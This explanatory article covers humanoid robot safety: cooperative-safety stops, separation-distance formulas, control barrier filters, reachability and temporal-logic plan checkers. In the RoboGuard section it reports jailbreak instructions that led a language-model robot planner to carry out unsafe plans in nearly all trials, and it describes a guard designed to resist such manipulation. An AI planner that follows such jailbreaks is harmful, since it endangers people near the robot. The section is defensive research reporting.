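The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) describes the next version, which Agility showed in March 2025. It carried its safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brought Digit to a controlled halt before the power went off, including when the link failed. This version also had an emergency-stop button, a handheld control unit for on-site staff, and FailSafe over EtherCAT. The safety controller met performance level d, a reliability grade for safety functions.

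Agility judged that this still did not guarantee the safety of people nearby. It has kept its deployed robots inside workcells, where physical barriers separate them from employees. The barriers work even if all the robot's software fails, but they also keep the robot away from most of the work. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said in a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), that a customer cannot put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

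Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026, in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The robot is meant to work in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without a fence, which is called cooperative safety. It uses sensors and AI software to look for people, and a separate safety controller triggers the response. The robot can move around a person, stop, or sit down, and it signals its next move with lights and sounds. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner.

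Sitting or kneeling solves much of the problem with a category 1 stop. The robot lowers its centre of mass while it still has power to control the movement, so a fall would release much less energy if the power then went off.

techAU reports that early access to this version should begin in the first half of 2027, with general availability by the end of that year. The schedule appears to have slipped, since *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*, a late-2025 brief from the news site OODA Loop, gave early 2027 as the target for full commercial availability. At the time of the announcement, Agility was operating in nine customer facilities and had logged more than 65,000 hours. Those hours are good evidence that Digit can do its job but weak evidence that it can share an aisle with people, because the earlier models worked behind barriers.

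### How much distance a stop needs

A robot without a fence has to begin stopping while the person is still far enough away. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance that leaves time for this. The formula first appeared in a technical specification for collaborative robots, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard moved it into a binding annex. In simplified form:

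S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + M

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time the robot takes to react, Tₛ the time it takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while braking. M is a margin. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the full version, in which the margin has three parts: how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, the uncertainty in the person's position, and the uncertainty in the robot's position.

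Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the default when the system doesn't measure their speed. The robot approaches at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.8 seconds. The margin is 0.3 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps walking until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Robot keeps walking before it brakes | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
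| Robot moves while braking | 1 × 0.8 ÷ 2 | 0.4 |
| Margin | | 0.3 |
| Total | | 2.5 |

Most of the distance allows for the person's movement before the robot stops, so stopping time matters a great deal. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to an arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds, stops in 100 milliseconds and has a hand that can move at 5 metres per second. Without the sensing margins, the arm needs only 0.236 metres, while the humanoid in the example needs 2.2 metres.

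Small changes to the example lengthen the distance considerably. The kneeling time below is an illustrative figure, not a measurement of Digit 5.

| Situation | Distance needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 |
| Stop takes 1.6 seconds instead of 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Robot walks at 2 metres per second and brakes at the same rate | 5.2 |
| Robot stops as in the original example, then needs 2 more seconds to kneel | 5.7 |

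The last row applies if engineers don't consider a standing humanoid safe, so a person must not reach it until it is down. If they let it stay standing but want people clear of it in case it topples, they could instead add its height to the original distance, which gives about 4.3 metres. The formula was written for machines that stay put once they have stopped, and it has no term for a fall.

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to find the highest speed a robot may have at a given distance from a person. With the braking rate and margin from the example, the humanoid could walk at 1 metre per second when the person is 2.5 metres away and at about 0.5 metres per second when the person is 1.5 metres away. At roughly 0.6 metres, it would have to be standing still. A robot can therefore slow gradually as someone approaches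 and avoid many full stops.

For a light curtain, Ding and colleagues use a simpler version, S = KT + C, where K is a fixed approach speed, T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for reaching through the beams. Their worst-case time of 1.1 seconds gives a distance of about 1.8 metres before the allowance, which is more than the shorter side of their workspace. They add that the distance must be larger if the robot is walking towards the curtain. T also depends on uncertified balancing software, so the calculated distance would be too short if the robot took longer to stop than it did in their slowest measurement.

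### When the stop depends on recognising a person

Every distance above assumes that the robot detects the person in time. A light curtain reacts to anything that breaks a beam, so it doesn't need to recognise people. A stop button relies on a human to spot the danger. Digit 5 has to detect people by itself in a warehouse full of shelves, carts and other robots. If it stopped for every nearby object, it would hardly move, so its software must distinguish people from things. Agility's chief executive says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the robot must recognise a human, "not a stone pillar", before it takes action.

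This puts an AI model at the start of the safety chain. The safety controller can be simple and extremely reliable, but if the model does not detect a person, the controller is not triggered. The category 1 stop, the safety messages and the ability to sit down don't help then either.

Even a detector with a low error rate will regularly miss people when it runs on a whole fleet. Suppose 150 robots each pass a person 100 times a day and the detector misses one person in 10,000. That is 15,000 encounters and an average of 1.5 misses a day. Most would be harmless because the robot's path would not cross the person's, but in the rest the robot could hit someone. Neither techAU nor Claims Journal gives a miss rate for Digit 5 in its report of the launch.

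A robot can also detect a person correctly but too late to stop safely. Suppose someone steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres from the robot in the worked example. At 1 metre per second, the robot needed to start stopping a metre earlier, when the shelf hid the person from all its onboard cameras. To stop in time, it would have to treat the corner as a hazard and slow to about 0.5 metres per second before reaching it. Kneeling quickly, as in the promotional video, makes a later fall less dangerous, but the person keeps approaching while the robot kneels.

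Agility's *Built for the Real World* says that makers should measure how well their safety models perform, identify the causes of failures, and keep monitoring the models after deployment in case their accuracy drifts. The company runs its human detection on a safety platform from NVIDIA, which can make the computing more dependable but can't ensure that the model recognises a person crouching behind a cart. In the McKinsey interview, Agility's chief executive says of cooperative safety that "we have solved it", but she needs the kind of performance figures her own company calls for to support that claim.

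Ding and colleagues fitted their G1 with an onboard laser scanner that stopped it near obstacles. They left the scanner out of their safety case because they had not established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of the robot's other systems. The light curtain remained their main protection.

Sensors in the building could cover some of the gaps in what the robot's own sensors detect. Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine information from several sources, including devices mounted around the workspace. With such a system, a camera above a blind corner could detect a person before the robot does. The warning would have to reach the robot by radio, and a watchdog would have to slow or stop the robot if the camera's signal disappeared.

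## How is a dangerous movement blocked before it happens?

Stopping a humanoid interrupts its work and can make it fall, so engineers also build in constraints that change or block a movement while the robot keeps working. The simplest are fixed limits on the joints, and more complex ones predict the result of a movement.

### Fixed limits

An angle limit keeps a joint within its range, and a speed limit caps how fast it turns. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, capped each arm joint of a Unitree G1 at 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second. If the hand is half a metre from the shoulder, the shoulder joint alone can move it at 0.75 metres per second. The elbow and waist can add to that speed, so capping each joint doesn't directly cap the speed of the hand.

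Torque limits have a similar gap, because the force at a point of contact is the torque divided by the distance from the joint. A shoulder motor limited to 30 newton metres can press with 60 newtons at a hand half a metre away, but with 300 newtons at a point on the upper arm 10 centimetres away.

Limits on contact force are instead based on the human body. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, sets maximum forces and pressures for 12 regions of the body. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, ISO has now taken its content into ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete industrial robot systems. When a robot clamps a body part, the 2016 specification allows 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the chest and 220 on the thigh. For a brief knock to the chest or thigh, it allows twice as much.

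Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring:

F = v√(μk), where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here v is the speed of impact, k the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ the moving masses of the person and the robot. Suppose the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's moving mass is 40 kilograms. If a robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms strikes the chest, the force stays below 280 newtons at speeds up to about 0.63 metres per second. If the robot's torso is moving too, raising the robot's moving mass to 40 kilograms, the limit drops to about 0.4 metres per second.

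This method is hard to apply to a humanoid because the mass behind a contact changes with the robot's posture and gait, and because many parts of the robot can touch someone. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) represents a G1 with 19 simple shapes. Pairing those with 12 human body regions gives 228 kinds of contact, without counting differences in posture, objects in the robot's hands, or fingers caught between its arm and torso. Engineers also can't lower the torque limits everywhere, because the legs need high torque to hold the robot up.

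ISO (2016) limits its specification to industrial robots, though it says the principles can be useful elsewhere. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the companion standard for the robot itself, excludes service robots and consumer products, so neither document covers a humanoid in a home.

### How a safety filter works

Fixed limits are the same whether the room is empty or full of people, whereas a safety filter takes the surroundings into account.

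Engineers first define a function h(x), where x is the robot's state, including its position and the positions of things around it. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. For keeping away from a person, h could be the distance to that person minus half a metre. The filter then imposes a condition on how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. The robot may approach quickly when h is large, but the permitted speed of approach falls as h shrinks and reaches zero at h = 0. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition stays in it. A function h for which the robot can always meet the condition is called a control barrier function.

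Many commands may meet the condition, so the filter picks the one nearest to the command that the robot's main software requested. In each control cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_requested‖²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here u is the command sent to the robot, and the last condition keeps it within the motors' limits. If the requested command already meets every condition, the filter does not change it.

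Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second, h is the distance between them minus 0.5 metres, and α is 1 per second. The distance may shrink no faster than αh, so the robot may approach the person at no more than αh minus 0.8 metres per second.

| Distance (m) | h (m) | Fastest the gap may close (m/s) | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Advance at up to 1.2 m/s |
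| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Advance at up to 0.2 m/s |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Must retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Must retreat at 0.8 m/s or faster |

If the main software keeps requesting 0.5 metres per second, the filter passes the command unchanged at 2.5 metres, cuts it to 0.2 metres per second at 1.5 metres, and reverses it at 1.1 metres.

A larger α lets the robot work closer to people at higher speed, but requires harder braking. Along the edge of the permitted range, the required deceleration is α times the closing speed. At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, the robot must brake at 1 metre per second squared if α is 1, and at 3 metres per second squared if α is 3. The humanoid in the earlier separation-distance example braked at 1.25 metres per second squared, which is not enough when α is 3.

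A real filter handles many such functions at once, and each adds one inequality to the optimisation. One function might measure the gap between the left hand and the torso, and another how far a joint is from its end stop. For balance, h can be the distance from the robot's centre of mass, projected onto the floor, to the edge of the area under its feet.

### Filters on real humanoids

The mathematics assumes that the robot moves as commanded, but a walking robot follows commands only roughly. In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) recorded about six minutes of walking with each of two controllers on a real G1, then trained a model to predict the difference between commanded and actual movement. Their filter used these predictions to correct the walking command 100 times a second, and used an onboard laser scanner to locate obstacles.

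In the single-obstacle tests with a plain filter, the robot either hit the obstacle or, when the filter was cautious enough to prevent that, took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, the robot passed the obstacle without contact. Outdoors, an operator steered the robot straight at people, and SHIELD kept it clear of them. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so these tests are more demonstrations than measurements of reliability.

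SHIELD's guarantee also only limits the probability of leaving the safe set during a short window, and the risks of successive windows add up. In the paper's simulations, a window lasted a tenth of a second, so a permitted risk of 1% per window would add up to 100% after ten seconds. The simulated robots failed far less often than the limit allowed, but the guarantee alone provides little assurance over a working day.

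Most humanoids now use a learned controller to turn a desired motion into joint commands. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) tested two filters, one that corrected the desired motion before it reached the controller and one that corrected the controller's joint commands. In one simulated task, the robot copied a movement that made its arms collide. In another, it made a karate chop towards a table that its hand was not supposed to touch. The results table gives averages over 100 trials of each method in each task, using one of the two controllers tested.

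| Filter | Time in self-collision | Deepest self-collision (mm) | Time past the table limit | Furthest past the table limit (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 97.4 | 20.6% | 424 |
| Before the controller | 8.5% | 12.1 | 12.6% | 100.3 |
| After the controller | 0.35% | 0.50 | 0.28% | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.03 | 0.05% | 0.02 |

A filter placed only before the controller did poorly because the controller overshot the corrected motion. On a real G1 robot, the filter after the controller also let the hand slightly past the limit during fast chopping motions. Morton and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the model of the robot's physics, and they recommend using both filters. Computing speed is no longer much of an obstacle, since their filters handled more than 300 constraints at least 1,000 times a second on a desktop computer.

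Another option is to use the filter only in training. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes a humanoid that learned to climb stairs while a filter corrected its actions, then climbed them without the filter. This lets the controller learn movements that suit the constraint, but nothing enforces the constraint after training.

Liu and colleagues tested a filter on a task that requires contact. Their G1 had to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches with a tool on its wrist, while an operator controlled its arms through a virtual-reality headset. Before the arm moved, software used images from the robot's head camera to represent the cabinets and nearby walls as boxes. It removed the chosen switch from the list of obstacles and kept the tool 5 centimetres from the remaining ones. After each attempt, the operator deliberately pushed the tool towards the wrong switch.

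In 12 attempts, the robot never touched the wrong switch. It operated the right one 10 times, and in the other two attempts the tool couldn't reach it. The filter changed about 8% of commands when the robot stood in one position and 27% when it stood closer to the wall. The arm lagged slightly behind its commands, so it crossed the 5-centimetre boundary, but by less than a millimetre.

The test also revealed ordinary software problems. The control loop missed its 20-millisecond target 461 times. In one attempt, the tool moved past the edge of a box into a position that the geometry software couldn't handle, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator intervened. The freeze was harmless because the switches had no power and the legs kept balancing separately, but it would be worse if the arm were pinning someone against a wall.

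### Reachability analysis

A filter that checks only distance can allow a state in which a collision is unavoidable. Suppose a humanoid is walking towards a glass door at 1 metre per second. It is 0.3 metres away and needs 0.4 metres to stop. The filter allows this state because the distance is still positive, but the robot will hit the door whatever it does.

Reachability analysis computes which states are past saving. It gives each state a value V(x), which is the lowest level that h will reach in future if the robot acts as well as it possibly can. For the robot at the door, V is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 metres, and the negative sign means that harm is unavoidable. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the standard rule for computing it:

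V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(next state) }

A state is therefore only as safe as its present condition or the best state the robot can reach next, whichever is worse. A computer applies this rule repeatedly, so low values of V spread backwards from the collision to the states that lead to it. The best escape is then the action that leads to the highest V. A filter can use V in place of h.

The classic method stores V on a grid, which doesn't work for a humanoid. A robot with 29 joints has 58 joint angles and speeds, and even ten values for each would require 10⁵⁸ grid points. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate V. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) does this on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions.

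But an estimate can be wrong in either direction. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) warn that a network covering many obstacle layouts can wrongly classify states as safe in rare layouts, without any sign of error. They designed their model so that its remaining errors are on the cautious side.

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error on a real G1. They trained a network in simulation to predict whether the robot, under its existing controller, would later lose its balance or be hit by something. Then they pushed the real robot and threw balls at it. The table shows how often the network classified a state as safe when it led to failure.

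| Task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping balance on flat ground | 0.2% | 20% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 6% | 31% |

A comparison network, trained directly on the outcome of each complete run, still missed 20% and 23% on the real robot. Much of the error therefore seems to come from the difference between simulation and reality, and a better training method alone won't remove it. The ball test was also made easier by a motion-capture system that tracked the ball and the robot. The network only turned the robot's headlight red as a warning and did not control the robot. With these error rates, it would be useful as an extra alarm but a poor choice as the only basis for letting a robot work near people.

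### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance pairs a capable but unpredictable controller with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor predicts the state that each command from the capable controller would lead to. If the trusted controller could still keep the robot safe from that state, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over. Safety depends only on the monitor and the trusted controller, so the capable controller can be an AI model of any complexity.

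A robot arm on a bench can stop as its fallback, but a humanoid's fallback has to keep the robot balanced, so it is much harder to keep simple. Yang and colleagues point out in the SHIELD paper that a learned fallback is as unpredictable in unfamiliar situations as the controller it replaces. Computing an optimal fallback instead requires an accurate model and often takes too much computation for a two-legged robot.

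Liu and colleagues applied a small version of the idea to the arm. If the tool reached the 5-centimetre boundary and the operator kept pushing, control passed from the filter to a routine that returned the arm to its starting pose. The operator then had to recalibrate the system and give an explicit command to resume. This worked in 11 of the 12 attempts, all but the one with the long freeze.

While choosing where the robot should stand, the team found a position where the arm's starting pose was 4.92 centimetres from the wrong switch, just inside the forbidden zone. The fallback, which returns the arm to its starting pose, would have moved it into that zone. The team added a check that the starting pose is at least 10 centimetres from the wrong switch. The return movement also bypasses the filter, so it is safe only if the path back is clear.

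### Where the guarantee lapses

A filter's proof applies only to the robot and room described in its equations. If a person is 1.1 metres away but the sensors report 1.4, the filter in the worked example solves its optimisation correctly and still lets the robot advance at 0.1 metres per second when it should be retreating at 0.2.

Several of the tests on real humanoids avoided this problem by giving the robot unusually good information. Lee and colleagues attached printed markers to the obstacle, and Chen, Sun and Liu used a headset worn by the operator to locate both the robot and the obstacles. Liu and colleagues used the robot's own camera, but they selected the relevant parts of the image for each scene. They also fixed the map before the arm moved, so it would not have included a hand that someone placed near the switch afterwards.

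Errors in the physics can be just as serious. Lee and colleagues simulated TOCABI, a humanoid of about 100 kilograms, with every part 20% heavier than its controller assumed. A plain filter still let through about half of the collisions between hands and torso, whatever the value of α. Their remedy adds a margin to the condition. For the distance example it becomes:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + 1/ε

With α at 1 and ε at 10, the robot must approach 0.1 metres per second more slowly than before, which allows for an error of that size in its actual speed. A smaller ε gives a larger margin. In the simulation, the lowest ε prevented every collision as long as α was moderate.

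On the real TOCABI, an operator repeatedly steered the hand towards a box. With ε at 30, the filter kept the hand clear all four times, but with ε at 50 it failed all three times, by up to 8 centimetres measured between the simplified shapes that represented the hand and box. The right setting depends on how large the errors can get, which engineers have to determine by testing the particular robot.

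Motor limits can also make the condition impossible to meet. If someone runs at the robot at 3 metres per second from 1.1 metres away, the robot in the example must retreat at 2.4 metres per second. If it can only walk backwards at 0.5 metres per second, no command it can carry out will meet the condition. *Can I join you?* (2026) applies a filter to a group of humanoids and, because it puts firm limits on their acceleration, calls the filter "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior".

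### When the constraints conflict

A humanoid reaching into a cupboard has to satisfy many constraints at once, and sometimes no movement satisfies them all. Chen, Sun and Liu, who worked with a G1 robot under more than 200 constraints, describe three causes. A collision may be physically unavoidable, for example when an obstacle approaches a robot that has no room to move away. The robot's posture may prevent a hand from moving away as fast as the filter requires. Or the constraints may conflict even though a safe movement exists.

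Their example of a contradiction is a wrist between two parallel shelves. If the gap is too narrow for the required clearance on both sides, one constraint requires the wrist to move up and the other requires it to move down. The robot could slide its arm out, but the optimisation has no solution, so it doesn't find that movement. The programmer determines what happens next. The simple filter they used for comparison sent the unfiltered command straight to the robot, which is about the worst possible default.

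Their own method works in two steps. It first ignores the task and finds the smallest total relaxation that makes the constraints compatible. It then looks for the command closest to the requested one that satisfies the relaxed constraints. Suppose each shelf constraint requires the wrist to move away from that shelf at 0.5 metres per second. The smallest relaxation, measured by the sum of squares, reduces both required speeds to zero. The wrist can then slide out but not move up or down.

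Separating the steps matters because a single optimisation can trade safety for progress on the task. In eight simulated tasks with 5 to 50 obstacles, the two-step method generally violated the constraints less than a one-step version. The team also used the method on a real G1 while an operator steered both of its arms into a cabinet and made deliberately risky movements. They report that it prevented collisions, but give no figures. They acknowledge that once the filter relaxes a constraint, it can no longer limit how far the robot violates that constraint.

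The most awkward conflict for a humanoid is between keeping its distance and keeping its balance. Suppose the robot in the worked example has to back away at 0.2 metres per second with both feet planted. If its centre of mass is 5 centimetres in front of its heels, it can lean back for a quarter of a second before it starts to topple, so it has to take a step to keep retreating.

This kind of filter doesn't plan steps, because it accounts for only the next instant. Morton and colleagues show that a standing robot with fixed feet can't avoid an approaching obstacle, however well the filter works. They added a second, simpler filter that treats the robot as a point on the floor and triggers a step when the obstacle gets too close. They describe this as safe in most cases but not firmly guaranteed. The same limitation appears when a robot walks under a low bar. Leaning back and crouching forward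 both avoid the bar at first, but leaning back leads to a fall.

If the robot has no time or room to step, it can't keep both its distance and its balance. Giving up distance is usually better, since a slow bump does less harm than a falling robot. But the filter prioritizes balance only if engineers have given it more weight, and Chen, Sun and Liu weighted all their constraints equally. If the robot touches someone, the fixed limits on speed and force determine how hard the contact can be.

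## How is a rule turned into a check on the robot's plan?

A rule such as "never carry hot liquid into a room where a child is" depends on what things mean, so it needs a guardrail rather than a safety filter. Someone must first write the rule in a form that a program can test against any plan. For agents run by language models, the dominant language for such rules is temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about sequences of events, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026).

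### Rules about sequences

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from statements that are either true or false at a given moment. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives the example "the robot is in the lab". LTL represents a plan as a series of moments, each with its own set of true statements, and uses operators to describe how that set may change over the series.

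The table shows three operators as *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) defines them for a four-legged robot. The example rules come from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023). The arrow means "if … then".

| Operator | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always: G p | p is true at every step | Never pick up the phone: G not (holding phone) |
| Eventually: F p | p is true now or at some later step | If you open the fridge, close it: G (fridge open → F fridge closed) |
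| Until: p U q | q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before that | Don't pick up the book before turning on the coffee machine: (not holding book) U (coffee machine on) |

As a side effect, the last formula requires the robot to turn on the coffee machine at some point, even if nobody wants the book. Yang, Raman and colleagues instead used a variant called "weak until" for this rule, which drops that requirement.

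### Checking a plan to carry tea

The rule about hot liquid needs two statements. Let *hot* mean that the robot is holding hot liquid, and *child* mean that a child is in the same room as the robot. The rule then becomes:

G not (hot and child)

Suppose someone in their home study asks a humanoid to bring a mug of tea from the kitchen. The robot can walk through the living room, where its world model shows a child, or through the empty hall.

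A program converts the formula into a state machine with two states, "permitted" and "violated". The machine starts in the permitted state. After each step of the plan, it moves to the violated state if *hot* and *child* are both true, and it never leaves that state. The plan passes if the machine is still in the permitted state at the end.

| Route | Step | Hot | Child | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
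| Living room | Pick up the tea in the kitchen | True | False | Permitted |
| | Walk into the living room | True | True | Violated |
| | Walk into the study | True | False | Violated |
| | Put the tea on the desk | False | False | Violated |
| Hall | Pick up the tea in the kitchen | True | False | Permitted |
| | Walk into the hall | True | False | Permitted |
| | Walk into the study | True | False | Permitted |
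| | Put the tea on the desk | False | False | Permitted |

Before the robot moves, the program works out each row from the world model and a description of what each action changes. For example, picking up the tea makes *hot* true.

Other rules need a state machine that keeps track of earlier steps. For the fridge rule, the machine enters a waiting state when the robot opens the door and leaves that state when the robot closes the door. An open door doesn't break the rule yet, because the robot could still close it later, so the checker rejects the plan only if the plan ends with the machine in the waiting state.

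Even the short formula for the tea doesn't match the English rule exactly. The rule is about carrying hot liquid into a room, but the formula also forbids the robot from picking up tea in a kitchen where a child is already sitting. The robot also violates the formula if a child runs into the hall while it is carrying the mug through, which it can't prevent. A closer version would add a third statement, true only when the robot enters a room. Engineers have to choose between these versions and decide separately what the robot should do with the tea if a child arrives.

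### How RoboGuard works

Engineers can write the tea rule in advance, but they can't write a formula for every object and room a robot will encounter. RoboGuard, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, uses a language model to write formulas for the robot's current surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, and RoboGuard's project page (2026) lists the paper in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*.

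Before the robot starts work, engineers give RoboGuard a few general safety rules and a description of what the robot can do. The team used three rules. Each check then has four steps:

1. A separate language model, also GPT-4o in the tests, receives the rules, the robot's description and the current world model. It does not receive the user's words.
2. The model reasons in writing about how each rule applies to the places and objects in the world model, then writes LTL formulas.
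3. An ordinary program tests the planner's proposed plan against the formulas, using a state machine like the one for the tea.
4. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. If it doesn't, the program substitutes behaviour that does, while keeping as close to the request as possible.

In the tea example, a general rule against endangering people might lead the model to write G not (holding the mug and in the living room). The program could then replace the route through the living room with the one through the hall.

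The separation in step 1 protects the guard from manipulation. A hostile user may get the planner to produce a harmful plan, but the model that writes the formulas never receives the user's argument. The drawback is that if a guest mentions a nut allergy, the guard has no record of it unless other software adds it to the world model. And if the robot updates its world model based on statements such as "the child has gone upstairs", users can still influence the formulas.

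### The tests on a wheeled robot

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot whose planner was based on GPT-4o. The test instructions asked for harmful behaviour and were worded to get past the planner's training to refuse such requests. The table shows how often the robot carried out an unsafe plan.

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
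|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Real robot | 100% | 0% |

The rate rose to as much as 5.2% in a harder version of the simulation, where the attacker could see the guard's internal workings. The planner's own training gave almost no protection against these instructions, so nearly all the improvement came from the guard.

The robot completed all of the harmless tasks with RoboGuard running. Each check took one query to the language model and about 4,330 tokens (word fragments). The written reasoning in step 2 used some of those tokens, but the guard performed significantly worse without it.

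These results are strong, but they come from a robot that mostly drives around and looks at things. A wheeled robot can usually stay where it is if the checker rejects its plan, but a humanoid may already be holding the tea when its plan changes. The substitute behaviour would then have to include putting the mug down out of a child's reach.

RoboGuard also stops checking once it has approved a plan, as *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out. If a child walks into the hall a minute after the check, the approval still stands. The robot could repeat the check before every step, but each check would require another query.

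### What the theorem covers

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove a theorem about the checker. Whatever the planner proposes, the plan that comes out satisfies the safety formulas. If the formulas are φ₁ to φₙ and the resulting plan is π, then:

π satisfies φ₁ and φ₂ and … φₙ

The result doesn't depend on how the planner works or how clever the hostile instruction is. However, the formulas must be consistent, because no plan could satisfy formulas that contradict each other.

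The theorem also helps explain the remaining 2.3% of failures. If the program works as proved, every unsafe plan it approved satisfied the formulas, so the formulas must have been wrong or incomplete.

*SafeInferCom* (2026) describes a system that checks a plan while a language model is still writing it. Its guarantee likewise doesn't cover mistakes in interpreting the task, gaps in the symbolic description of the world, or failures of perception and movement.

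Each of these could make the tea rule fail. If the child has moved to the hall since the robot last saw her, the checker computes *child* as false and approves the route. If the world model lists "mug" with no temperature, *hot* is false and every route passes. The robot can also trip on a rug while following an approved plan. Or it can satisfy the formula at every step by delivering the tea to an empty room, but leave it on a low table where the child finds it ten minutes later.

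Probabilistic versions of temporal logic could help with an uncertain world model. Engineers can require that a plan keeps the rule with a probability of at least, say, 99.9%, rather than requiring that it never breaks the rule. If there were a 5% chance that the child was in the hall, the hall route would fail the check. The method needs accurate probabilities, though. If the robot were wrongly almost certain that the child was elsewhere, it would still approve the route.

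### Errors in translating rules

People find it hard to translate English into LTL. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports that this task was "fraught with errors", more so than the study's other tasks. One misconception involved "until", the operator that caused trouble with the coffee machine.

Language models also make many mistakes, often in formulas that look correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system built for this kind of translation, and 93.7% of its formulas were well formed but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning. For general-purpose models from 2024, at most 15.4% matched. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tested three systems that had to connect each phrase to something in a particular world, such as a warehouse. Their accuracy ranged from 26% to 60%, and the main difficulty was making that connection.

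The most dangerous errors make a rule too weak. Suppose a model translates the tea rule as:

G (child → F not hot)

This means that whenever a child is in the room, the robot must eventually stop holding hot liquid. The formula is well formed and mentions the right things, but the living-room route satisfies it because the robot puts the tea down in the study. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counted the errors in language models' failed translations. Of these formulas, 23 could be true even when the system broke the requirement. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement.

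These benchmarks are in one way stricter than a robot needs, because a formula counts as wrong if its meaning differs from the intended one, even if it would still block the dangerous plans. RoboGuard's low failure rate suggests that a model can write good enough formulas when the robot has few possible actions and the rules mostly concern where it may go. A humanoid that cooks and handles medicine would need formulas with a much larger vocabulary.

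### The safety chip

With the safety chip, the 2023 system that supplied the rules in the first table, an expert states each constraint in English, a language model translates it into a formula, and the expert corrects the formula before the robot uses it. The approach relies on the finding that checking a formula is easier than writing one, even for experts.

The planner proposes one action at a time. A state machine blocks any action that would break a constraint, and a language model then explains the violation to the planner so that it can propose a different action. In one example, the planner declared the task finished after the robot had put a book on a shelf. The state machine rejected this because two constraints still required the robot to deliver some mail and go to the television.

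Yang and colleagues first tested the chip in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, with GPT-4 as the planner. One set of constraints concerned the order in which the robot visited four rooms, and the other also covered handling objects. "Safe" here means only that the robot obeyed the constraints it was given.

| System | Room order: safe | Room order: completed | Objects: safe | Objects: completed |
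|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without constraints | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Constraints in the planner's instructions | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The unchecked formulas allowed some violations and also stopped the robot from finishing tasks it could have done within the rules.

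The team then tested a real Spot, a four-legged robot, on two tasks with up to ten constraints each. With checked formulas, the robot obeyed the constraints every time and completed 98% of the tasks. When the constraints were only part of the planner's instructions, it obeyed them 34% of the time, and never when there were more than five. The team assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures, and the system had access to the states of the objects, so the trials tested little beyond the checking.

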